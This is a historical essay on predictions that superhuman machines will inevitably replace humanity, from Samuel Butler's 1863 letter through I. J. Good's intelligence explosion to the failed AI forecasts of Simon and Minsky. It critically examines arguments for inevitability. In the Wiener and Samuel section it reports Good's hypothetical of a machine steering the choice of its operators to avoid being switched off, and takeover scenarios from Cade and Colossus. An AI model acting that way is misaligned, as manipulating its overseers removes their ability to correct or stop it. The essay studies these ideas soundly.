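# The claim that superhuman machines will inevitably succeed humanity, and its critics, from the 1960s to the 2010s

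## The claim and its history before 1959

Machine succession is the replacement of humans by machines as the most capable and most powerful agents on Earth, whether or not humans die out. Scientists and writers have predicted it since the 1960s, among them the mathematician I. J. Good, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. They expected people to build superhuman machines, meaning machines that outperform humans at nearly all intellectual work, and several added that no decision could prevent this. Critics have disputed the prediction for just as long, some because they doubted that anyone could make such machines work and others because they doubted that history has a fixed course.

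The idea that machines will succeed humanity is older than the electronic computer. It appeared in 1863 in a letter by Samuel Butler to a New Zealand newspaper. Butler later published *Erewhon*, a novel in which people stop machines from replacing them.

### Possible, probable, unavoidable, desirable

Writers on machine succession often run together four statements:

- Superhuman machines are possible: no law of nature rules them out.
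- They are probable: someone will more likely than not build one, perhaps by a given date.
- They are unavoidable: someone will build one whatever anybody decides.
- They are desirable: it would be good for machines to take over, or at least wrong to resist them.

If superhuman machines are unavoidable, they are also possible and probable, but they could be possible or even probable without being unavoidable. A physicist could show that a thinking machine breaks no law of nature without showing that anyone will pay for one. A forecaster who puts the chance at 90% still leaves a 10% chance that it won't happen, and has not said whether that includes people choosing to stop. Whether succession is desirable is a separate question, since someone can dread it while thinking it unavoidable, or think it worth working for even though it could be avoided.

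The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, similarly divide people who expect AI to transform society into two camps. The "strong" camp holds that the transformation must come, and the "weak" camp that it probably will. Their example of the weak camp is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2009 forecast depended on present trends continuing and on machines of the required ability being feasible, both of which he thought likely but not certain. A single way of avoiding the outcome is enough to refute the strong position, which Fisher and Severini think carries a formidable burden of argument.

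Much of the trouble with the claim comes from confusing "it will happen whatever we do" with "it will happen if work continues". A solar eclipse will happen whatever we do, while a bridge under construction will be finished if the crew keeps working. Nearly all the evidence for superhuman machines resembles the evidence about the bridge, because faster chips and better programs come from people's paid work. To show that such machines are inevitable, one must also show that this work will continue whatever anyone decides. That is a question about governments, firms and researchers, so knowledge of computers does not settle it.

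Three arguments for inevitability recur in the literature. The evolutionary argument is that machines are the next stage of evolution and will displace humans as fitter forms displaced earlier ones. The trend argument extends a measured growth curve, usually of computing power, until machines surpass humans. The competition argument is that rivalry between firms or states ensures that someone will build superhuman machines, because whoever holds back loses to whoever does not. (Good's "intelligence explosion" of the 1960s, in which machines design ever better machines, concerns what happens after the first superhuman machine exists.) Only the competition argument directly addresses the missing premise about people, which the other two usually assume.

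### Technological determinism

The more general view behind all this is technological determinism, the idea that technology develops along its own course and society must follow. The political scientist Bruce Bimber found that people used the phrase for quite different ideas, and he distinguished three of them in a chapter for *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), a collection edited by the historians Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx.

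One is norm-based and holds that a society comes to judge everything by efficiency and output alone, so that technology seems to run by itself. For example, a transport ministry might approve whichever road scheme saves the most minutes per pound and consider nothing else.

Another concerns unintended consequences. People adopt a technology for one purpose and it has effects nobody chose. Families bought cars to get about more easily, and a few decades later many lived in suburbs where nobody could manage without one.

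The lawlike sense, which Bimber calls "nomological", is much more demanding because it requires laws that determine, given the state of technology, what kind of society comes next. The usual example is Karl Marx's line "The hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord", to which he added that the steam-mill gives you the industrial capitalist. The economist Robert Heilbroner placed the line at the head of his essay *Do Machines Make History?* (1967).

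Bimber concluded that only the lawlike sense should be called determinism, and that a theory of history that met it would be implausible. The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?*, a review of the collection, adds that he wanted to remove the word from the debate altogether. His distinction matters for machine succession because only the lawlike sense implies that an outcome will happen whatever we do. A society governed by efficiency norms can adopt other norms, however hard that may be, and a society that keeps running into side effects can look further ahead or correct course afterwards. There is plenty of evidence that societies follow efficiency norms and run into side effects, but none of it shows that an outcome is fixed.

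In the same volume, the historian Thomas Hughes took a middle position that he called technological momentum. He argued that society shapes a large technical system while it is young, but finds it much harder to change once it has matured. If Hughes is right, whether people can still stop a technology may depend on the decade, and a writer who says they can't has to say when they lost that ability.

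Several contributors also distinguished between whether determinism is true and whether people believe it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a sentence by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who argue that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". Fisher and Severini see one such consequence in the pressure to develop AI first. People who think the machines are coming anyway have a reason to build them before a rival does, and building them makes the prediction seem more accurate.

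### Samuel Butler's letter and *Erewhon*

By the 1840s, machines that made other machines were a familiar part of British industry. The narrator of *Coningsby* (1844), a novel by the future prime minister Benjamin Disraeli, calls the sight a cause of "curious, and even awful, speculation". In July 1860, within a year of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, the American botanist Asa Gray explained natural selection by asking his readers to imagine boats that could breed. People would pick the best for each use, and the in-between shapes would die out. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about self-reproducing machines, describes this as perhaps the first published comparison between biological evolution and the evolution of technology. Three years later, Samuel Butler reversed the comparison, using evolution to explain machines.

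Butler (1835–1902) was a Cambridge graduate who had gone to New Zealand to farm sheep instead of becoming a clergyman like his father. He read Darwin soon after he arrived. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed a letter he had signed "Cellarius".

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler argues that machines have developed much faster than animals and plants, advancing from the simple lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship. He thinks usefulness to humans acts on machines as natural selection acts on living things, so that improvements accumulate and old forms vanish. He expects watches to drive clocks into extinction one day, and he likens the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe to a vestigial organ, because it was once a broad foot that kept the hot bowl off the table. Meanwhile, people are giving machines more and more "self-regulating,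 self-acting power", which he expects to do for them what intellect did for humans. He concludes that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

Butler describes a rather comfortable future in which humans are to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. Machines will treat people kindly, he says, because they need people to feed them, repair them and produce their young. He grants that machines might eventually reproduce without help, but thinks that day is very remote. He then states the inevitability claim about as baldly as anyone has since, writing that the upshot is "simply a question of time" and that no truly philosophic mind can doubt that machines will come to rule.

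In the next paragraph Butler calls for "war to the death" against the machines. He wants people to destroy every one of them and return to the primeval condition of the race, which would be a pointless demand if the outcome were fixed. If anyone objects that destroying the machines is impossible, he answers, that would only prove that human servitude has already begun. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, take him to have believed that humanity had passed the point of no return. That seems to go further than the letter does, because Butler says only what would follow if the objection were sound and leaves the reader to judge whether it is.

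The argument also fails to show that succession is inevitable. In Butler's mechanism humans do the selecting, so clocks go extinct only if people stop buying them. People could, at least in principle, select differently, whereas no animal could have stopped natural selection. Butler himself noted in a footnote that human selection works faster than nature's and makes mistakes. His only reason for expecting the process to continue is that people want better machines and will therefore keep improving them.

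Butler developed this argument in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about an imaginary country. Three of its chapters, "The Book of the Machines", reproduce a treatise by an Erewhonian author who fears that machines will supplant humanity. The treatise answers the objection that machines can't reproduce by arguing that a machine need not copy itself, any more than a flower that depends on bees for pollination, and that other machines helped to make almost every existing machine. It also explains better why people keep building machines. They spend an "incalculable amount of labour and time and thought" on making machines breed better because they believe it is in their interest, and machines thrive by exploiting that belief, as parasites do. In this account, the pressure to improve machines comes more from the market than from any law of nature.

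The treatise persuades its readers, and civil war follows. Its author first wants to destroy all machines, then concedes that people would be extinct in six weeks without any. The Erewhonians settle on destroying everything invented in the previous 271 years. This is an early depiction of relinquishment, a deliberate decision to stop developing a technology judged too dangerous, and it includes the bargaining over where to draw the line. The novel is not evidence that a real society could do this, but it shows that Butler, who first set out the evolutionary argument, could imagine people hearing it, believing it and acting to prevent the outcome it predicts.

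*Erewhon* also contains an opposing view, which Butler had tried out in a second article for *The Press*, "Lucubratio Ebria" (1865). In that article he treats machines as extra limbs that humans have added to their bodies. On this view, machines cannot succeed humanity because they are not a separate species.

Samuel Butler's letter to Charles Darwin of 11 May 1872 is the best evidence of how seriously he meant the claim. He called the idea that machines will supplant the human race an "obviously absurd theory", which he had first developed "for mere fun". He explained that in *Erewhon* he wanted to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible. His target was the *Analogy of Religion* (1736), a defence of Christianity by the theologian Joseph Butler. A month later, in the preface to the novel's second edition, he again denied that he had been laughing at Darwin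 and described the chapters on machines as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy".

There is some reason to discount this. Reviewers had taken the chapters for mockery of Darwin, whom Butler admired, so he had a motive for telling Darwin that he had meant nothing by them. He had also returned to the theme repeatedly over nine years, which suggests that it was more than a joke to him. The novelist E. M. Forster, who learned from Butler, praised his habit of muddling the actual with the impossible until readers cannot tell which is which. Even so, *Babbage Meets Darwin* goes too far in assuming that the speeches in *Erewhon* represent Butler's own thinking, because his letter to Darwin flatly contradicts this. He probably found the argument absurd as a forecast but interesting as a puzzle. Citing him only as a prophet leaves out that he was also the first to identify a possible flaw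 in the prophecy, which is that it relies on an analogy.

Others took up the idea of machine succession without the irony. Around 1867 the young economist Alfred Marshall described to a Cambridge discussion club a learning machine made of wheels and bands, which might build others like itself and so be subject to natural selection. In an 1879 chapter, George Eliot imagined machines that inherit the planet and carry on everything humans did, but without being conscious. Their lack of consciousness bears on whether succession would be desirable, a question most early writers skipped.

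Taylor and Dorin surveyed this literature, mostly in English, from the 1860s to the 1950s, and found that most of its authors treated the evolution of ever more intelligent machines as inevitable. They single out one exception, the Czech playwright Karel Čapek, whose *R.U.R.* (1920) gave English the word "robot". In his play the robots cannot make more of themselves without a secret formula, which the humans keep in a safe. The agreement among the rest is weak evidence, because an author writing about a machine takeover has no plot if the characters cancel the research early on. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal, who was writing a forecast rather than fiction, was more careful in 1929. He called normal man "an evolutionary dead end" and expected mechanical bodies to come next, but he allowed that people might choose a simpler life instead, or that the species might split in two.

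### Henry Adams's law of acceleration

The American historian Henry Adams based the argument on numerical trends rather than biology. In 1904 he proposed a "Law of Acceleration", using figures that showed world coal output doubling about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. According to Fisher and Severini, he took this as a sign that technology in general grows exponentially. He later extended the law to "Thought" and concluded that the curve would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

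A doubling every ten years cannot give that result, because an exponential curve gets steeper forever but is finite in every year, so it never becomes vertical. Adams got his dates from a different rule, in a 1909 essay that divided history into phases. He supposed that the length of each phase in years was the square root of the length of the one before. The mechanical phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The square root of 300 is a little over 17, so an electrical phase would end in 1917. The square root of 17 is about 4, so the next phase would bring thought to its limit in 1921. In case he had ended the mechanical phase too early, he also tried a length of 400 years, which gives later phases of 20 and about 4.5 years and puts the limit in 2025.

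Adams's calculation rests on a single duration, which he chose, and on a rule for which he had almost no evidence. The result also depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60 months, or five years. If Adams had counted in months, thought would have reached its limit in 1905, four years before he wrote. The coal trend was based on real measurements, but it did not last. The world mined roughly ten times as much coal in 2020 as in 1900, whereas doubling every decade would have multiplied output by about four thousand.

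Adams contributed the form of the trend argument: choosing a quantity that has grown steadily, treating it as a measure of overall progress, and extrapolating the curve to a date. Each step can fail separately, and all three failed in his case. He was not predicting succession, because he did not have thinking machines in mind.

### Turing and von Neumann

After the Second World War, people who designed computers took up the question. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had laid much of the groundwork for computer science, discussed it in a 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", published only after his death. He asked his audience to assume that thinking machines were possible. He thought such machines would soon surpass human powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the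 machines to take control", he concluded, citing *Erewhon*.

Turing's "therefore" depends on the assumption that somebody has built the machines and left them running. He expected opposition, some of it from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, but he did not ask whether it might win. His citation of *Erewhon* is odd because the opposition wins in that book. He repeated the warning in Butler's treatise but left out what the Erewhonians did about it. His remark was bold for 1951, when there were only a handful of computers in the world. It is reasonable enough as a conditional forecast, but it gives no reason to think that the condition must come true.

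The word "singularity" entered the subject through John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who had helped to design some of those computers. He used it in conversation and never published the remark. His friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled it in a memorial article in 1958, the year after von Neumann's death. Ulam wrote that von Neumann had said technology was advancing faster and faster, so that humanity appeared to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which life could not go on in its familiar form.

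In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. The comparison therefore concerns prediction as well as speed, since an extrapolation that works before the point gives no guidance beyond it. In Ulam's account, von Neumann spoke only of the appearance of approaching a singularity. He was also talking about technology in general. The sentence Ulam reported does not mention thinking machines, and human affairs "as we know them" could end in a world that humans still ran. Most later authors narrowed the word to mean the point at which superhuman machines make the future unpredictable to humans. Some still use it for any very fast technical change, as von Neumann seems to have done.

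## 1959 to 1966: the intelligence explosion

I. J. Good lectured at an IBM laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, in December 1958, the same year Ulam published von Neumann's remark. Good, a British statistician, had worked with Turing on German codes during the war. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that the two were already discussing intelligent machines while they were doing this work.

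The lecture was about the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would learn to recognise shapes without detailed programming. IBM published the text the next June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). Good thought little of Rosenblatt's theorems, which Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn, but he liked the general approach. Near the end, Good said that once someone had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, it could design a better one, and then "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". People would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. The result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the matter, so he thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

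Turing had told his audience in 1951 that machines would soon outstrip humans. Good supplied a mechanism, in which each improvement leads to further improvement. He had come close to this idea in his *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines* (1951), where he guessed that a machine would probably go from being intellectually inferior to humans to being superior once it could do its own programming. In *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about dangerous machines, the blogger lukeprog noted a related idea in von Neumann's 1949 lectures. Von Neumann argued that automata below a critical size can build only automata simpler than themselves, while those above it can build more complex ones, in a process that "can become explosive".

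Good also suspected that a mechanical brain would not be much use until it neared a critical size. If so, the world would go very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. He thought it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, because that would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. So in his first account of the explosion, researchers could change how it went by choosing what to work on.

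### The argument in steps

The version that everyone quotes comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which he had finished in May 1964. It takes up three sentences of a long paper, most of which is about how brains store memories and meanings. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. An "ultraintelligent machine" is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
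2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
4. That better machine could do the same, and so could each of its successors.
5. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
6. People need never invent anything else, so long as the machine is "docile enough" to explain to them how they can control it.

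The argument is sound as far as the first improved machine. If people designed the original, and it is a far better designer than they are, it ought to be able to improve on their work, unless their first attempt was already the best possible machine. Good doesn't write out the fourth step, which needs premises he leaves unstated.

I. J. Good's argument assumes that somebody will build the original machine and put it to work on its successor. It also assumes that design is the slow part of the job. But a new computer takes materials, factories and testing too, and finishing the design sooner doesn't make a chip factory quicker to build. Most importantly, each machine must be able to improve its successor by enough to keep the process going. Even if every machine is a better designer than the one before, the process could stall if each improvement is also harder to find.

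Good considers whether a machine would be willing to design a better one. He mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses for fear of losing its job, and he answers that it could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. His answer doesn't address the possibility that a machine might be unable to design a much better one.

Part of the conclusion doesn't need an explosion. A machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity has left human intelligence behind by definition, before it designs anything. What the explosion adds is speed and distance. (The philosopher David Chalmers later rebuilt the argument as formal premises, one of which *David Chalmers' "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis"*, a summary of his paper, credits to Good.)

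### An illustration with numbers

Good gave no figures for how much better each machine would be or how long it would take to build, so the ones here are only an illustration. Suppose the first machine's skill at designing machines is 1 on some scale, and each generation is 50% better than the last. Because better designers work faster, the second generation takes two years to build, the third takes one year, the fourth takes six months, and so on.

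The building times are 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never add up to more than four years, however many generations there are. Ability starts at 1 and grows by half with each generation, so it increases without limit within those four years. It reaches 58 after ten generations, about a day and a half before the end of the fourth year, and more than 3,300 after twenty, with two minutes left.

If each improvement is instead half the size of the last, starting with 50%, then 25%, then 12.5%, ability goes from 1 to 1.5, to 1.88, to 2.11, and levels off near 2.4 times the start. There is no explosion, even though each machine still designs one better than itself, forever, as the argument requires.

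| Improvement per generation | Time to build each generation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | Two years, then halving | Passes any level you name within four years |
| 50% every time | Always two years | About 58 times the start after 20 years |
| 50% every time | Two years, then 50% longer each time | About 5 times the start after 20 years |
| 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on | Any | Never reaches 2.4 times the start |

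In general, ability grows without limit only if the sum of the percentage gains does too. This can happen even if the gains shrink. With gains of a half, then a third, then a quarter, and so on, ability rises by half its starting level every generation. For ability to grow without limit by a fixed date, the times taken to build each generation must also add up to a finite total.

No real process would follow the top row to the end, because machines would have to design and build their successors in two minutes. But Good's argument didn't require infinite growth. If the top row held for ten rounds before some physical limit intervened, the result would still be an explosion for most purposes. "Unquestionably" is still the wrong word, because the outcome depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next, and nobody in 1965 had measured that.

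The physicist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if one could build such a machine at all, one could probably make it ultraintelligent "at double the cost". He gives no evidence for this. Even if he is right, his claim covers only the step from human level to well above it, not later machines in the series.

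### A guess of 1978 and a possible ceiling

Good had written more frankly about how one might get to the first machine in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of his 1962 collection *The Scientist Speculates*. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby but spent only about a million of them on human forms, so he infers that the main problem is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, one could probably then build the machine equivalent of a human baby, and for "a further small percentage increase in cost" a baby Newton or better. People could educate this machine, teach it how they had made it, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

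The route rests on two weak assumptions. The first is that the time something took to evolve measures how hard it is to engineer, although evolution isn't directed at intelligence and much of that time produced other traits. The second is that a machine equal to Newton would take only slightly more to build than one equal to a baby. Presumably Good had in mind that Newton's brain was built on much the same plan as everyone else's. But if so, nobody knew what made the difference, so nobody knew what to add to the machine.

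He guessed, "for what it is worth", that all this would happen in 1978. He expected the cost to be very high, although "cheap at the price". He based this estimate on the ten billion or so neurons in the human cerebral cortex, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches that receive signals. He added that he might have overestimated, since electronic parts would one day run about a million times as fast as neurons. In 1958 he had suggested $100 million for a machine good enough to start the explosion. In 1965 he put the cost of simulating a whole human brain and body at $100 billion, or ten dollars a neuron.

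Good also admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it more likely than not that there was none. If there was one, people might have to make do with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information and that wrote uninspired music and poetry at great speed. He then hoped for rapid progress from specially bred human geniuses, who might even find a way to get machines past the ceiling. In a footnote, he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, would become impossible to organise, as companies and countries can when they grow too large, though he thought there were better explanations of why people aren't cleverer.

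An editor of the volume added a bracketed note after Good's text, suggesting that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make headway. The editor's example, psychical research, is dated, but the objection still holds up. If designing better machines is one of these problems, the gains shrink and the process belongs in the bottom row of the table. Three years later Good wrote "unquestionably" without mentioning either the ceiling or the note.

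His dates were as follows:

| Year of statement | What Good expected |
|---|---|
| 1958 | A really useful artificial brain in 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", so between about 1972 and 1988, if it came within a century at all, which he thought odds on |
| 1962 | The explosion in 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" before the end of the century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine within a few decades |

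The last entry comes from the abstract of Good (1970), *Some future social repercussions of computers*. The century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, but one miss doesn't show that a forecast of "more probable than not" was unreasonable. Good had also said that the conclusions of his 1965 paper were mainly his own opinions. He was certain that an explosion would follow the machine, but thought it only slightly more likely than not that anybody would build one by 2000. Barrat calls the argument a "proof" and says that Good thought the milestone "inescapable and beneficial". That doesn't fit the paper, in which Good says the machine's value would be enormous but that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant.

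The paper opens, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good was pleading for the machine to be built, which suggests he didn't think it was inevitable. He worried in particular about money. A colleague had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth £100 billion or more to the world, and Good valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He doubted that anyone would put up more than £100 million, and remarked that even this might be hard to get "without first building the machine!" He hoped that by 1980 or so, what people achieved by working closely with computers would persuade donors to give more.

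### Rivalry between nations

Governments were the obvious donors, and in 1966 the British author C. Maxwell Cade argued that they would pay. In the passages that lukeprog quotes, Cade says that building a machine of superhuman intelligence would take a major national effort, and that any nation that made the effort would want to use the machine for major policy decisions. A nation led by a superior, unemotional intelligence would quickly dominate the world. He thinks this alone is "sufficient to guarantee" that somebody will try, if not in the West then in a country more used to dictatorship. Other nations would then have to hand control to machines of their own or submit to those that already had, and the process would end in a single authority over the Earth.

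This is an early and unusually clear statement of the competition argument. Vernor Vinge, who quoted Good's definition in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), later made it central to the case for inevitability. The competition argument gives a reason, missing from Good's argument, to expect people to build the machines even if they would prefer not to. But it guarantees less than Cade says. A large prize guarantees at most that somebody will try for it, and the attempt may fail, as attempts to turn lead into gold did for the rulers who wanted it.

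Cade's own account raises a further difficulty. He describes an "awful dilemma": if a government restricts what its machine knows, the machine makes poor decisions, and if it doesn't, the machine in effect runs the country. But then the winning government's machine would rule the world, rather than the government itself. A leader who understood this would have a strong reason to stay out of the race and to make sure that rivals did too. There was a recent precedent for such restraint. In 1963, shortly before Cade wrote, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The precedent is limited, because a computer program is harder to detect from abroad than an atmospheric test. Cade's case is strongest if leaders don't foresee the dilemma, or if they foresee it but don't trust anyone else to hold back.

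Good had imagined the same contest in 1962 and was cheerful about it. He thought that if America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines would meet at a summit conference and presumably decide to merge, which was "a possible route to world government". He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations. He doesn't explain why a machine that had merged with its rival without asking either government would then obey the UN. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, published in the same year as Cade's book, an American and a Soviet defence computer join forces in much this way and take over the world.

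### Machines as the next stage of life

Other writers of the 1960s argued from evolution rather than politics. The British science fiction author Arthur C. Clarke did so in "The Obsolescence of Man", a chapter of his book *Profiles of the Future* (1962). He thought it only half true that humans had invented tools, because tools had also shaped human evolution. Ape-men who used them came under new pressures, and their descendants developed cleverer hands and larger brains. Clarke saw the computer as the latest tool, and he expected this one to succeed humanity itself. He thought technological evolution, which is far faster than biological evolution, would continue where biology left off.

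The story about ape-men is plausible, but it only weakly supports the forecast. Their tools changed which of their children survived, and the ape-men were eventually replaced by their own descendants, not by the tools. Clarke's forecast, like Butler's, also depends on people continuing to improve the machines. Unlike the ape-men, his readers had been told where he thought that would lead, and they might choose to stop.

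Clarke didn't much mind the prospect. He ended the chapter with Nietzsche's image of man as a rope stretched between the animal and the superhuman, and thought that humanity would have served a noble purpose. In *The Mind of the Machine* (1968), an essay for *Playboy*, he called the thinking machine the ancient dream "most fraught with promise and peril". Good was less sure that anybody would be there to enjoy the result. In a 1970 passage that lukeprog quotes, he supposed that humans had died out and that machines couldn't be conscious, so the machines' complex society would go on with no one to take an interest in it. He gave this "zombie world" a value of zero, but ranked it above many human societies because most people in them had lived in such misery that he thought the total was negative.

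In *Intelligence in the Universe* (1966), Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway extended the evolutionary argument to life on other planets. In their view, a species intelligent enough to develop technology will soon build artificial minds that surpass it, so the most advanced intelligences in the universe are probably machines. Machines would then succeed humanity just as they normally succeed biological life elsewhere.

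MacGowan and Ordway had no example of a civilisation that had built its successors, and only one example of a civilisation, humanity. An observed pattern would have been excellent evidence, but theirs was the same expectation that Good and Clarke held about humans, applied to other civilisations. Using it as a reason to expect succession on Earth would be circular. It also leaves out civilisations that considered building successors and stopped. Astronomers had no evidence of either kind.

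### Wiener and Samuel on responsibility

By 1964 these worries had reached the business press. *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune*, listed the fear that computers would push most people into a "humiliating and intolerably inferior role". It distinguished this from the fear that the machines' neat decisions would tempt people to stop making moral and social choices for themselves. Two well-known researchers had already argued over whether a machine could escape its makers' control.

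Norbert Wiener was the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) entirely rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it. People took this to mean that a machine's makers could always step in and change its course. But machines that learned to play games were already developing strategies their programmers hadn't foreseen. Wiener argued that even if people could in principle understand everything such a machine did, they might understand it too late, because the machine works so much faster than the people judging it. He advised people to be quite sure, before switching on a machine they can't effectively interrupt, that the purpose they have given it is the one they really want.

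Arthur Samuel of IBM had written the best known of the learning programs, which played draughts (checkers) better than he did. He published a refutation of Wiener in the same journal, *Science*, a few months later. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will of its own. He argued that its apparent intentions are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he wrote, "nothing comes out which has not been put in".

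Samuel and Wiener were partly arguing about different things. Samuel was right that his program never departed from its rules, but Wiener was right that Samuel still couldn't predict its moves. Good gave a similar example. A program had proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image. Good thought this proof was better than one its programmers would have found. It followed entirely from what they had put into the program, yet it surprised them. Wiener's warning depends only on this kind of surprise, since a machine with no will can still do a great deal of damage in pursuit of a badly chosen goal.

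Samuel could reply that people would notice the damage and pull the plug. Good considered that suggestion in 1970, in another passage that lukeprog quotes. He wrote that a machine could recommend its own operators and see that they were well paid. It could choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. All of these moves depend on people accepting the machine's advice, which was Burck's other fear. Good concluded that people should watch the "motivation" of machines as they watch that of politicians. He proposed an association to study the dangers, and hoped people would thoroughly discuss the safeguards by 1980.

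Wiener and Samuel both held humans responsible, and neither position allows for a machine takeover that happens regardless of what people decide. Samuel thought responsibility always stays with the programmer, so a takeover could only be something people had done to themselves or to each other. Wiener thought people can lose control of machines, so they must exercise their responsibility early, when they choose what to build and what to ask of it.

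### Good's change of mind

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. After his death his former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave a copy to Barrat, who quotes from it. In it, Good recalled opening his 1965 paper with the claim that the survival of man depended on an ultraintelligent machine. He explained that he had written this during the Cold War and now suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival". He also thought that "because of international competition, we cannot prevent the machines from taking over", and that "we are lemmings".

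Good's 1998 statement doesn't address the explosion itself, but it shows that his view of the people had changed. In 1965 he had feared that they wouldn't find the money, and by 1998 he feared that they couldn't stop. He now held for the first time that the outcome was unavoidable, because he had added Cade's premise about rival nations to his own argument about machines. Barrat was struck by the reversal and took it as confirmation of his own fears. It is weak evidence, since Good gives the premise in half a sentence, doesn't defend it, and doesn't say which nations he has in mind. The Soviet Union, whose machine he had once expected to join up with the American one, had broken up seven years earlier.

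## 1965 to 1980: failed forecasts and doubts that the machines could be built

Good was speculating about machines that other people would have to build, and some of those people were just as optimistic. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who had helped found the field of artificial intelligence, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In *The shape of automation for men and management*, Simon (1965) went much further, claiming that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years. If he was right, machine succession might affect people who were already halfway through their careers.

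### Simon's twenty years

Muehlhauser (2016), by the blogger lukeprog writing under his own name for the funder Open Philanthropy, reads the sentence in context and dates it to 1960, before the book. The deadline was therefore 1980, or 1985 if one counts from the book.

Simon added that people would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage over them, a principle economists call comparative advantage. Suppose a machine does accounts a hundred times as fast as a person but drives a digger only twice as fast. While machines are scarce, more work gets done if they do the accounts and people do the digging. Simon expected people to keep doing some manual work, some face-to-face services and some of the less routine problem solving.

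Muehlhauser takes Simon's appeal to comparative advantage as a sign that he may not have been predicting general human-level intelligence. That seems too generous, because comparative advantage applies even when one side is better at everything. But the context does show that Simon wasn't predicting that machines would replace humanity. He pictured companies in which people spent less time on the daily work and more on maintaining the system that did it.

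The technical claim had not come true by either date. The commercial successes of the early 1980s were "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to one narrow job. The first, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year, but it couldn't do anything else. No computer beat a reigning world chess champion in a match until 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

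### The forecast in *Life*

The other famous forecast of the period may be partly invented. In November 1970 *Life* magazine published *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human. The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that. This forecast added dates to Good's intelligence explosion. Other researchers told Darrach that fifteen years was more realistic, but he reported that all of them agreed the machine would come.

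Minsky denied the quotation at once and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described the robot hurrying from office to office, although one of its builders said that the team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach. The dates in *Life* may not be Minsky's, but he had made a confident forecast under his own name in 1967, when he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

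The eight years ended in 1978, and according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the intelligent machine seemed no closer than it had at the end of the 1960s. Most researchers hadn't expected it so soon. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, while 42% thought they would take more than fifty. American Heritage reports that by 1982 Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

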